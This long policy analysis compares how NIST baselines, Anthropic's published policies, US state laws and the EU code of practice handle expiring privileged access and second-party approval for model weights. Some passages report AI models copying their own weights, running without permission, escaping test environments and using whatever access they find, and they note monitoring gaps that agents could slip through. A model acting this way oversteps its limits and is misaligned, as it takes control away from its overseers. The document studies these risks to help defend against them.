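| Starting point | AC-2(11), usage conditions | AC-2(6), dynamic privileges | AC-3(2), dual authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate baseline | No | No | No |
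| High baseline | Yes; the developer sets the conditions | No | No |
| SL5 Standard v0.1 alone | No | No | Yes; the developer lists the actions |
| High baseline plus SL5 Standard v0.1 | Yes; the developer sets the conditions | No | Yes; the developer lists the actions |

A developer could follow the foundation's advice on compensating controls and still overlook both omissions, because it would be looking for places where the baseline's assumptions don't hold for AI hardware, and neither omission involves AI hardware. For example, the high baseline would also let a hospital give a database administrator permanent rights.

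The foundation does present the high baseline as a starting point and recommends adding overlays. Its call for strong access controls on checkpoint storage could include expiring rights and a second approver. But its threat model consists of capable states and sophisticated insiders, which NIST's baselines expressly leave out. A developer that accepts this threat model already has reason to add AC-2(6) and AC-3(2), without first finding a gap specific to AI.

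The developer would then have to account for checkpoints when filling in the blanks in the controls. A training run that saves a checkpoint every hour produces 720 in 30 days. If the developer's list for AC-3(2) covers only the finished model, an engineer with access to checkpoint storage can copy the latest checkpoint without anyone else's approval.

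## What AI developers have published about access to model weights

In May 2025, Anthropic said that its employees needed a second party's approval to access model weights and that this access expired automatically. Under its current policy, Anthropic promises measures that are at least as robust but can change the specific controls. In August 2026, it also reported reducing the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights, but did not say how many were left.

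Each developer writes its own policy in its own terms, so Anthropic's wording doesn't show what OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI do or have promised. An assessment of any of those companies has to start with that company's own documents.

### Which statements bind Anthropic

Anthropic has committed itself to some controls, described some it already uses, and named some it hopes to have. It did so in documents that differ in how binding they are.

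Anthropic's main policy on catastrophic risk is the voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026. It calls for Risk Reports every three to six months that describe the risks of Anthropic's models and the safeguards in place. It also calls for a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals that the policy describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic (2026) gives the roadmap's goals as of October 19.

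Anthropic discussed two-party control in *Frontier model security* (July 2023). In October 2024, it added a non-binding plan for protecting weights to the page where it records changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It then described working controls in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), *Sabotage Risk Report* (February 2026) and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026). AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards against the theft and misuse of models that might help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction.

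| Date | Wording | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Recommended practices that Anthropic was "in the process of implementing" | *Frontier model security* | Recommendation, partly in practice |
| October 2024 | "remove persistent, high-privilege access to model weights"; "Grant temporary access" | ASL-3 plan | Aspiration, labeled non-binding |
| May 2025 | "obtain authorization from a second party at the time of the request" | ASL-3 report | Description of practice |
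| May 2025 | "given for only a limited period, timing out automatically" | ASL-3 report | Description of practice |
| February 2026 | "Privileged cloud identities require re-authentication hourly" | *Sabotage Risk Report* | Description of practice |
| July 2026 | "we will maintain equally or more robust measures over time" | Policy, version 3.4 | Commitment to a level of protection, not to a control |
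| August 2026 | "Reducing human and automated accounts with standing access" | Security post | Description of progress, without figures |
| October 2026 | "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027 | Roadmap | Aspiration |

### How the two-party control works

An engineer who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification, and get a second party's authorization at the time of the request. Her access expires automatically after a limited period. Software enforces these steps, so she can't skip the approval.

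Anthropic says a main benefit of time-bound, multi-party access is that the compromise of any one account is less likely to expose the model weights. A thief who had only an employee's password would also need that employee's key and a second party's agreement. Anthropic adds that the control gives its security staff less to monitor. If three people have access on a given afternoon, an attempt by a fourth to read a weight file is easy to notice.

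Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the announcement that accompanied the May 2025 report, lists the control among practices borrowed from other security-conscious organizations.

The published description leaves out how long the permission lasts and whether the engineer can renew it. The limited period could be two hours or 30 days. Anthropic may have omitted these details for security, since it redacts some documents to avoid telling attackers too much about its protections. Without them, an outsider cannot calculate the share of hours in which the engineer's access is usable, which was possible for the two-hour grant in the earlier example.

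It is also slightly unclear who the second party can be. The October 2024 plan called for "employee approval". The May 2025 report uses the broader term "second party" but describes the approval as peer review, which suggests a human colleague rather than a policy engine. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the engineer may choose the colleague.

The approval covers access to the weights rather than each command. The October 2024 plan would limit what an approval allows by granting access "only via the smallest set of necessary permissions", which amounts to just-enough administration. The 2025 description of two-party control doesn't repeat that phrase, but the same report lists least privilege among Anthropic's other access controls.

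A limit on outbound data would help restrict what someone with temporary access could do during the access window. In May 2025, Anthropic had "preliminary" limits on the rate at which data could leave the environments that hold weights, and expected to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights in full undetected. By August 2026, it had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Data can then leave only by routes that someone has opened, so it matters who can open a route and whether that also takes two people.

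### The insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers groups such as criminal hackers, terrorist organizations and corporate spies, along with "basic" insiders. Anthropic defines basic insiders as people who have neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. An engineer who has persistent access, or who can request time-limited access, falls under "sophisticated" insider risk. That risk is out of scope, so Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 would stop such an engineer.

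These are the people who use the two-party control. The control should still make theft harder for a dishonest engineer, because a colleague has to approve her access. But Anthropic could meet ASL-3 even if such an engineer could deceive her colleague fairly easily.

The exclusion became explicit only in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on May 14, 2025, the same month Anthropic activated ASL-3. Earlier wording had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic calls the change a minor revision, but it is a large one for the administrators of a weight cluster, because a systems administrator with a grudge and no foreign backing would previously have been in scope and is excluded under version 2.2.

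There is a case for that limit. Some people need access to the weights, and a company that isn't confident it can stop them from misusing that access should say so. The SL5 Standard, which aims much higher, expresses uncertainty about whether a private company can vet its staff well enough.

The labels "sophisticated insider" and "basic insider" are misleading because they describe a person's access, not their skill. An engineer who can request access to the weights counts as a sophisticated insider even if she only plans to walk out with an unencrypted drive, while a skilled hacker in the finance department who cannot request access counts as a basic insider unless a state has recruited him.

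Under this definition, Anthropic can bring more of its staff within scope by reducing the number of people who can request access. To use invented figures, if 200 of 1,000 employees could request access, ASL-3's claims would not cover 20 percent of the company. If Anthropic cut that number to 50, the excluded share would fall to 5 percent.

It is less clear whether the exclusion for insiders covers staff of the cloud companies that host the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical essay, argues that "insiders" naturally means people who work at Anthropic, so the exclusion doesn't cover employees of Amazon or Google, and ASL-3 would have to protect against them too. This reading is plausible, since the list of groups in scope uses the words "internal employees".

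Anthropic says its two-party control applies to "any employee needing access to model weights". A cloud provider's administrator isn't Anthropic's employee and may reach the same machines through the provider's own tools. Anthropic says that partners must implement equivalent controls, and its examples include role-based access, code review by several people, audit logs, protections against insiders and approval of access for model deployments. The examples don't include a time limit or a second approver for each request for access to the weights. "Equivalent" could cover both, but a customer would have to ask whether it does.

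### The standing access that remained in 2026

In October 2024, Anthropic planned to remove persistent, high-privilege access to model weights. In August 2026, it listed fewer accounts with standing access among the results of a company-wide security effort. That effort began in early April 2026 and took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

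This is hard to square at first with the May 2025 report, under which any employee had to ask each time. If that rule had no gaps, there should have been little standing access left to reduce. Several explanations would make both statements true:

- An administrator of a system that contains weights may have no permission to read them. She could still have standing access to the system, and perhaps the means to give herself the missing permission.
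- The May 2025 rule was about employees, while the August 2026 statement also covers automated accounts, which programs use.
- Anthropic had exceptions. In May 2025, it was still working on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls".
- The August 2026 statement also covers systems that contain customer data, so some of the accounts may never have come near a weight file.

The first of these would be the most worrying, because administrator rights on a machine are often enough to read its files. The second is probably at least part of the answer. The servers that handle customers' requests have to load the weights at any hour, including after a crash, and a program can't touch a security key or justify a request to a colleague. Some automated accounts will therefore keep standing access however strict the rules for people become.

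The security of such an account depends on who controls the program that uses it. If the engineer can change the server's software by herself, she can make it copy the weights to another location without ever requesting access in her own name. The October 2024 plan addressed this risk by pairing multi-party authorization with mandatory code review. In the May 2025 report, Anthropic described extra reviews for some changes to repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure, and required cryptographic signatures on the changes.

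Anthropic also used Claude to help review routine changes, particularly when an author made a minor edit after someone had approved the change. Late edits are a well-known way to slip something past a reviewer, so they are worth checking. Anthropic describes Claude's role with the word "augment", which suggests that people still take part but doesn't establish that a person reads every late edit.

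#### Hourly logins

The February 2026 report adds that Anthropic's privileged cloud identities have to log in again every hour, to limit the opportunity for anyone who steals credentials. This limits sessions, as NIST's AC-12 does, but doesn't make an engineer's access rights temporary.

The time limit does help against a thief who copies a user's open session but doesn't have her security key. A session copied at a random moment has 30 minutes left on average, which is still enough to copy a one-terabyte model twice over the ten-gigabit link in the earlier example. Anthropic therefore combines the limit with other controls. Users can log in to systems containing weights only from approved company devices, and requests for sensitive operations fail if they come from outside approved network locations. The thief would have to work from a machine inside Anthropic's network, where the company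 has a better chance of detecting him through its monitoring.

None of the 2026 statements gives the number of accounts with standing access before or after the reduction. Anthropic's wording would fit a fall from 400 accounts to either 380 or four. Publishing both totals, with people and programs counted separately, would reveal little to an attacker and would show whether the October 2024 plan had largely succeeded.

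### AI agents with privileged credentials

Anthropic increasingly treats its own models as possible insiders. Its February 2026 report on sabotage considers the possibility that a model copies its own weights out of the company or keeps running inside it without permission. Its October 2026 roadmap includes a goal to collect central records of all critical AI development work by January 1, 2027, and to use AI to search them for concerning behavior by insiders, "both human and AI".

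Anthropic explained in August 2026 that its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional approaches to access and monitoring. Since "automated accounts" presumably include those that agents use, the reduction in standing access should apply to agents too. The post doesn't mention an expiry time or a second approver for an agent's credentials. It describes monitoring and containment instead:

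- software reviews records of most forms of internal agent use after the fact;
- the most autonomous agents run in a sandbox (an isolated environment) or under classifiers, which are programs that screen their actions;
- an automated review checks changes to infrastructure code before they take effect.

Review after the fact is weak protection for weights, because a full copy can take minutes. A classifier that blocks an action before it happens is much better. Anthropic built one in the summer of 2026 for tests of its models and for some training environments. It stops an attempt to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. This is an automated policy check rather than approval by a second person. Because it checks for escape attempts, it might not block an agent that uses access somebody had given it.

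The two-party control has a weakness when agents work on an engineer's behalf. An agent can't easily open a session alone because it can't press her physical key, but she might open an approved session and let the agent work in it. At one command every two seconds, the agent would issue 3,600 in two hours, and neither she nor the colleague who approved her request is likely to read them all. The colleague would know what he was approving only if the approval system required her to specify whether an agent would use the access and which commands it could run.

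Monitoring also has gaps. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's blog commentary on the company's August 2026 Risk Report, includes an entry on "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". Those resources don't necessarily include weights, but a company that relies on monitoring instead of expiring access is more exposed when monitoring fails.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems while taking security tests. These incidents are poor evidence about access to weights because they happened in an outside evaluator's environment, where someone had mistakenly left internet access open, and Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute. They do show that an agent will sometimes use whatever access it finds, which is a good reason to remove credentials it no longer needs.

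For AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets, version 3.4 of the policy again emphasizes disclosure more than restriction. Anthropic says it will report on its models' capabilities, its monitoring and the overall risk. The policy lists internal compartmentalization and restrictions on what models can access in a separate column of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic expects to be able to meet but does not guarantee.

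### When nobody can approve

Anthropic's description of two-party control doesn't cover what happens if the approval system is down or no second party answers. Its reference to "exceptions and bypasses" shows that some ways around its controls existed in May 2025, but not whether any were for emergencies. A bypass might equally have been an old system that didn't yet support the new approval software.

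Anthropic planned to reduce these exceptions and to track how quickly its staff resolved them. This suits ordinary exceptions, but an account of last resort should be listed separately so that a team aiming for zero exceptions doesn't remove it.

### What the policy promises, and how that changed

Anthropic's binding policy has never been as specific as its description of its own practice. Version 2.2, in force when Anthropic activated ASL-3, required the company's measures to make it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic expected these measures to include access management and "weight access minimization and monitoring". The clause on access controls didn't mention a second approver or a time limit. Anthropic chose two-party control as one way to meet the requirement.

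Version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, was a comprehensive rewrite. Later 3.x versions keep its structure, which separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic says the change responds to a collective action problem: if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic says it can't commit on its own to following the industry-wide recommendations for this reason.

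For its own part, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons. The policy describes protections against misuse in some detail, including classifiers that screen users' questions and the model's answers, but summarizes security as "a number of noteworthy security controls".

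Those classifiers don't protect against theft, since a thief can run the weights without them. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, have identical weights. Fable 5 is public and has broader blocking classifiers, while Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. Anyone who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5's. Only the controls that the policy mentions most briefly would prevent this.

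Anthropic's policy links the words "ASL-3 protections" to the May 2025 announcement, which names two-party authorization. If Anthropic stopped requiring a second approver and put nothing in its place, it would clearly not meet the policy's standard of maintaining or improving those protections.

But the policy also includes the caveat "Specifics may change". Anthropic could replace the approver with an automated check and a much lower limit on outbound data, and argue that the combination was at least as robust. That might be true against an outsider with a stolen password, but probably not against an engineer who has a legitimate reason to copy weights to an approved machine, a threat that ASL-3 doesn't cover anyway. Anthropic would judge both points itself. The promise is best read as a commitment to a level of protection that currently includes a second approver.

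Outsiders have some chance of learning about such a change because Anthropic must keep its practice in line with the safeguards described in its Risk Reports or report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later Risk Report. This rule doesn't directly apply to the May 2025 document, which is not a Risk Report, but if a Risk Report describes two-party control, Anthropic can't drop it without reporting the change. Risk Reports come three to six months apart, so the public might still wait about half a year to find out, and Anthropic may redact details from the public version. It promises to share the full version with at least 200 employees, some of whom would presumably notice if they no longer needed a colleague's approval.

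#### Recommendations for more capable models

At higher levels of AI capability, the policy recommends that developers have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", one step below the top of RAND's scale. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, the policy also recommends controls that keep even malicious insiders with the highest access from gaining significant help in causing a catastrophe. Under the policy, these controls should restrict the chief executive and the most privileged technical employees.

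This would bring the engineer back into scope. A developer could hardly meet it while the engineer could access weights without anyone else's approval, so expiring access and a second approver would be natural ways to comply, although the policy mentions only compartmentalization, controls and monitoring. Anthropic's own plan for that stage relies mostly on monitoring, with AI systems analyzing comprehensive logs.

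The policy also has commitments that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic aims to follow its recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. If Anthropic had such a model, or was about to, and had clear evidence that no competitor would have one soon, it would delay development and deployment as needed until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained. The commitment to delay would lapse once Anthropic no longer believed it had a significant lead.

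### What the roadmap might change

The roadmap's broadest security goal, "Leveling up across the board", is to achieve a strong majority of a list of improvements by July 1, 2027. Anthropic could therefore meet the goal without introducing expiring access for every administrator, even if that were on the list.

The goal's date has not moved since the spring. In the May version of its roadmap, Anthropic (2026) postponed part of a more experimental project from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on this goal. In October, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centers and the security of its computing platform, because it is building more of its own data centers and running more software directly on physical servers. As a result, Anthropic's own staff, rather than a cloud company, will increasingly hold the low-level administrator logins, including those to the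 servers' baseboard management controllers.

Anthropic considered but didn't select the project most directly relevant to the engineer. It was a pilot in which all work with the models, including research and training, would go through an application programming interface (API) instead of the raw weights. A researcher would send a request to a program that holds the weights and receive the result without getting access to the weights file. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of earlier versions of the roadmap, includes the pilot in a list of candidate projects from February 2026.

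Giving researchers access to models through an API would do more than a time limit, because most researchers would have no direct access to the weights at all. Anthropic's October 2024 plan already called for research tools "without direct access to model weights". However, someone would still have to administer the machines behind the API, and research into a model's internal workings would need an interface that can run complicated code without letting that code export the weights.

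In April 2026, Anthropic began two other projects: a prototype of a highly secure research environment and a method for proving which model produced an output. The February list included only possible projects, so the API pilot's absence from the April round doesn't mean the company rejected it.

In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments and started to put some of the necessary controls into production, and it planned to run models for users in isolated environments "in the near future". It had not focused on the corresponding physical security. An isolated network would make it much harder for an engineer with full administrator rights to send weights out, but without physical controls, she could still carry them out on a drive.

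### Certificates and outside checks

In its May 2025 report, Anthropic lists four attestations and certifications:

- SOC 2 Type 2;
- ISO 27001;
- ISO 42001, for the management of AI systems;
- CSA STAR Level 2, a Cloud Security Alliance program in which an outside assessor examines a cloud provider's security.

Anthropic also says that its security program incorporates standards from NIST SP 800-53, but it doesn't name a baseline or any control. As the earlier comparison of commercial standards showed, a company can hold the first two while its administrators keep permanent rights. ISO 42001 sets requirements for how an organization governs its AI work, so it can't substitute for a test of access to weights. Anthropic doesn't specify in the report whether any of the four covers the machines that store the weights, or whether the auditors tested the two-party control.

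The outside audits of Anthropic's initial ASL-3 design are more relevant, and Anthropic says they produced important suggestions for improvement. Auditors can confirm that a design requires a second approver, but someone has to test the working system to confirm that a request without one fails. Anthropic also hires outside testers to attack its systems, whose tests could easily include one person trying to read a weight file alone.

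Under version 3.4 of the policy, an outside party will check roughly once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. The review explicitly excludes substantive outcomes, so it might confirm that a Risk Report came out on time without showing whether an engineer's access to the weights ended when it should have.

Anthropic has recently committed to embedding independent evaluators, who would have deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support this, including what access the evaluators need. The evaluators could start checking the two-party control without access to the weights, using a list of requests with each approver's name and the times at which access began and ended.

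## How far developer commitments match the benchmarks

None of the main benchmarks for privileged access combines an expiry rule, a second approver, legal force and an outside check. Anthropic says access to its model weights expires and needs a second party's approval, which goes further than NIST's high baseline on both points. But Anthropic has promised to maintain a level of protection, not those two controls, and neither the new US state laws nor the EU's code of practice requires them.

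### The benchmarks and the developers

In the table below, "silent" means that a document doesn't address the question. The company may still have the control, since it can revoke every grant of access after an hour without saying so publicly. "Open" means that only the company's own documents could settle the question.

The grades for Google DeepMind rely on AI Lab Watch, a newsletter about AI companies' safety plans. According to AI Lab Watch, the company's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels generally aligned with RAND's SL2 to SL4 but gives no details. Google DeepMind may have revised the framework since.

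| Benchmark or developer | Does the privilege expire? | Who must approve it? | Is it mandatory? | Who verifies it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST high baseline | Temporary accounts do; others only if the organization sets a time limit under AC-2(11) | Someone approves the account once; silent on later grants and commands | For high-impact federal systems | Agency officials, assessors and inspectors general |
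| NIST optional enhancements | Yes under AC-2(6), if the organization defines it that way | Two people under AC-3(2), for actions the organization lists | Only after someone selects them | Whoever assesses the system |
| CISA's Optimal stage | Yes; no maximum period | Software can; silent on a second person | No | Mostly the agency itself |
| Defense Department, Target level | Yes on the stricter reading, where possible | Silent on a second person | For the department's components, by September 30, 2027 | The department |
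| Defense Department, Advanced level | Yes; no maximum period | Software, as appropriate; silent on a second person | For some components, by fiscal 2032 | The department |
| RAND SL3, SL4 and SL5 | The definitions are silent | The definitions are silent | No | Nobody |
| SL5 Standard v0.1 | Silent | Two people, for actions the developer lists | No | The developer's own security managers, for its facilities |
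| Anthropic, practice described in May 2025 | Yes; period unpublished | A second party, for each request | No | Outside auditors reviewed the initial design; open whether they tested this control |
| Anthropic, policy version 3.4 | Silent, but refers to protections that include it | Silent, but refers to protections that include it | A voluntary promise about the level of protection | An outside party checks procedures, not outcomes |
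| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Silent | Silent | No; the framework recommends levels | Open |
| OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI | Open | Open | Open | Open |

Only the Defense Department's two levels have both an expiry rule for ordinary administrators and a deadline, and at Target level the expiry rule exists only on the stricter reading. A private developer that wanted both expiry and a second approver would have to select the two NIST enhancements itself.

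The practice Anthropic describes resembles that combination but is narrower. The Defense Department's rule applies to administrators in every application where just-in-time access is possible, whereas Anthropic's two-party control applies to employees who need the model weights. An administrator of a neighboring system, such as the one that deploys software to the weight servers, might be subject to the Defense Department's rule but not to Anthropic's control.

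RAND's levels don't mention time-bound or multi-party access because RAND defines each one by the attacker it should withstand. Companies have largely copied this approach. The conference talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* describes RAND's report as very influential on company policies, whose lower tiers tend to match ordinary commercial practice and whose SL3 tier aims to deter non-state hacking groups. A framework written this way can set serious security goals without mentioning any access controls, and it gives outsiders nothing specific to check.

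### How the grading works for two developers

A document meets the expiry benchmark if privileged access ends by default after a set period or once a task is done. Anthropic's phrase "timing out automatically" meets the benchmark. "Least privilege", "access minimization" and "periodic review" do not, because an engineer can keep permanent privileged access under all three.

To meet the approval benchmark, the document has to name a second party and connect that party's approval to a grant of access or an action. A manager's approval of an account on the engineer's first day doesn't count.

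Anthropic's May 2025 report matches the benchmarks on both time-bound and multi-party access, while Google DeepMind's framework matches them on neither. The framework's recommendation to be "generally aligned" with SL4 might lead the company to adopt a two-person rule, but the wording allows other measures and the recommendation does not commit the company to following it.

If only commitments count, and not descriptions of current practice, Anthropic loses both its matches. A lenient grader might give its policy partial credit for referring to protections that include two-party authorization, but a strict grader would mark it silent because the specifics may change. Google DeepMind's grades stay the same because none of them depended on a description of practice. Under strict grading, the two companies get the same grades on expiry and approval.

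The strict grading shows what Anthropic could drop without breaking its word, but it is a poor guide to whose weights are better protected. A specific account of a working control is decent evidence that the control exists, since employees would notice if it were false. A vague promise is weaker evidence, even if it is more binding. Merging Anthropic's two rows would hide this difference, whichever grade the merged row received.

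### What outsiders have estimated

Thiergart estimated in her May 30, 2025 talk *Security* that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4, and some other developers were much lower.

Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which then had about 40 people from across the industry, so she was better placed than most outsiders to judge. But she presented this as her own estimate, noted that nobody had stated it publicly, and didn't assign any company a level or explain how she scored them. The estimate is also a year and a half old and predates Anthropic's company-wide security effort.

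If she was right, most developers could not yet claim to stop a dishonest engineer, because RAND's scale starts to cover insiders at SL3. She also said weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to reduce this. Time limits on cluster access do not protect those copies.

A forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, similarly puts most developers at SL2 to SL3. This is only weak confirmation, because few people know enough to make such an estimate and they may well have talked to each other.

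In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND report, concludes from public commitments that the leading companies do not currently plan to secure their systems robustly. For example, Google DeepMind plans to use SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event. Nevo thinks SL2 would stop professional opportunists but not cybercrime syndicates or insiders. A company aiming only for SL2 therefore has little reason to require a second approver.

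AI Lab Watch interprets OpenAI's published security themes as SL2 or slightly better. The newsletter calls the wording fuzzy, so another reader could reasonably choose a different level. A company's actual security may also be better or worse than its plan.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practices at frontier developers do not reach SL5, the top of the scale, and that on the present path developers probably won't reach it before AI can automate AI research. The institute has an interest in this conclusion because its chief executive co-leads the task force, but no developer in the table claims to have reached SL5.

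None of these assessments tested whether an engineer's access to weights ends on time, or whether an access request fails without approval. A RAND level can't substitute for that test, because RAND's analysis covers 38 ways of attacking a developer, and a company with strict time limits could still score badly for weak physical security. The outside audits of Anthropic's ASL-3 design are more relevant, but auditing a design doesn't establish that the controls work in operation.

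### State laws that make a company's own words binding

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws. All three apply their main duties to "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties.

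The framework requirements in these laws don't mention time limits on access or a second approver. They do cover insiders, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes insiders with access to the systems that process weights. But a company could meet the requirement by disclosing that it does little about insiders.

The phrase "unreleased model weights" is best read as covering models that the public already uses through a website, as long as the company hasn't published the weights, because the laws use a separate term, "deploy", for making a model available. The phrase could also be read as leaving those models out.

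The duty to comply with the framework gives a company's own wording legal force. Imagine that a developer could publish either of these sentences:

- *Access to weights expires within 24 hours and needs a colleague's approval.*
- *We apply access controls appropriate to the risk.*

A company that commits to making all privileged access time-bound would breach its framework if one engineer had permanent access, whereas it is hard to think of an arrangement that would clearly breach a vague commitment. A cautious lawyer would recommend the vague one, so the laws may discourage the precise commitments that would be most useful.

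California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each subject. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore stop requiring a second approver and explain the change afterwards. The change would still become public much sooner than through Anthropic's Risk Reports, which might not reveal it for half a year.

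SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that knowingly and falsely claimed to require a second approver could therefore be breaking the law, even if the claim appeared outside its framework. The ban doesn't require the company to keep the control, and Anthropic's May 2025 report predates SB 53.

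According to the law firm Akerman, neither California nor New York has a clear mechanism yet for checking that developers follow their own frameworks. California does provide for reports from employees, and an engineer with permanent access would be well placed to report a company that denied such access existed.

New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. A single sentence about appropriate controls would be harder to defend under that wording, though the framework section doesn't define "detail".

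According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce the act and issue rules. It could perhaps use those rules to make developers specify how long privileged access lasts. BillTrack50 (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The smallest companies that the main duties cover have $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2 percent of that.

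Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 7, 2026. From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must publish a framework and hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Neither California nor New York has such an audit requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the act, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York.

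The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail and report whether the company has "substantially complied". If the framework limited each grant of access to 24 hours, the auditor could check the start and end times. If two of forty engineers had permanent access, the auditor might still find substantial compliance but would have to describe any material deviation. If the framework required only appropriate controls, the auditor would have no time limit to test. SOC 2 has the same weakness, since its auditors test the controls a company chose to describe.

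Because the three states list nearly identical subjects, a developer would probably publish one framework for all of them. The Illinois auditor would then check the text the company also relies on in California and New York.

The three laws may not last in their present form. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the California and New York laws could be prime targets of a presidential order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that burden the industry. The White House has also called for federal legislation to override state laws on AI development.

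#### A theft that nobody has to report

California, New York and Illinois also require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the authorities, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. Unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft, counts as such an incident on its own only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an engineer sold a copy of the weights to a competitor and no one was hurt, the company would generally not have to report it under these provisions.

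Reported thefts would be a natural source of evidence about which access controls fail, but a state's annual summary could show no incidents even if model weights had been stolen from several developers.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. They can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. The code's security measures, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, are far more specific than the state laws. A signatory has to:

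- keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights;
- encrypt stored weights, and decrypt them only for legitimate use and into memory that doesn't persist;
- authorize only the people and software that need access to the weights, enforce this with multifactor authentication, and check it at least every six months;
- limit the number of people who can reach the weights through interfaces without extra protection;
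- run background checks on people who could reasonably obtain access.

An engineer who uses her access rights every week would probably keep them at each six-monthly review. None of the security measures requires those rights to expire or a second person to approve their use.

A signatory must also have "zero trust architecture", which could arguably require just-in-time access under CISA's maturity model. But the code does not specify a stage of that model, and at the Initial stage a 30-day access grant that renews automatically might be enough.

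A signatory can replace any of the listed measures with an alternative that achieves the same objective, and can phase the measures in as its models become more capable. None of the security commitment applies to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, and there is little reason to require two approvers for access to such a model.

Under the code, a signatory gives the European Commission's AI Office a report describing all its security measures before putting a model on the market. The report must explain how the measures meet the company's security goal and how far they align with standards or other guidance, such as RAND's report. A company that required a second approver would have to include that requirement, so the AI Office should learn more about access controls than the public does.

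Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the AI Office gets this report without redactions, except those required by national security law, and can ask for further records. A signatory must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that the model was involved, even if nobody has been injured.

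Receiving a report about a control doesn't test whether the control works. The code calls for frequent attempts to break in, as appropriate, and for regular outside security reviews if the company's own expertise is inadequate. A company could avoid the outside reviews by deciding that its expertise is adequate. The chairs who led the drafting expected the chapter to cover only about 5 to 15 providers, but they urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

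### Does secrecy justify vague commitments?

Developers have a good reason to withhold some details. An attacker could use a list of the automated accounts with standing access to choose which programs to compromise, and the names of the approvers to choose whom to phone while pretending to be a colleague. A list of unresolved exceptions would be even more useful to an attacker.

Other details would help a thief very little. Suppose a developer revealed that each grant of access lasts two hours. A thief who had taken over an approved session would learn that he should hurry, but in the earlier example he needed only thirteen minutes to copy a one-terabyte model. An outsider would learn much more, because the two-hour figure distinguishes a real time limit from a 30-day grant.

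The usual reply to the secrecy argument is that auditors can check sensitive details in confidence. Illinois law lets auditors see unredacted material, but the developer can require them to read it on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, similarly argues that security concerns should not block outside evaluations that matter for safety, and that evaluators should themselves get least-privilege, time-bound access.

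An auditor of access controls needs less than that, because she can test the controls without accessing the weights. But she becomes another person who knows where the weak points are, so the developer should show her only the controls she is testing.

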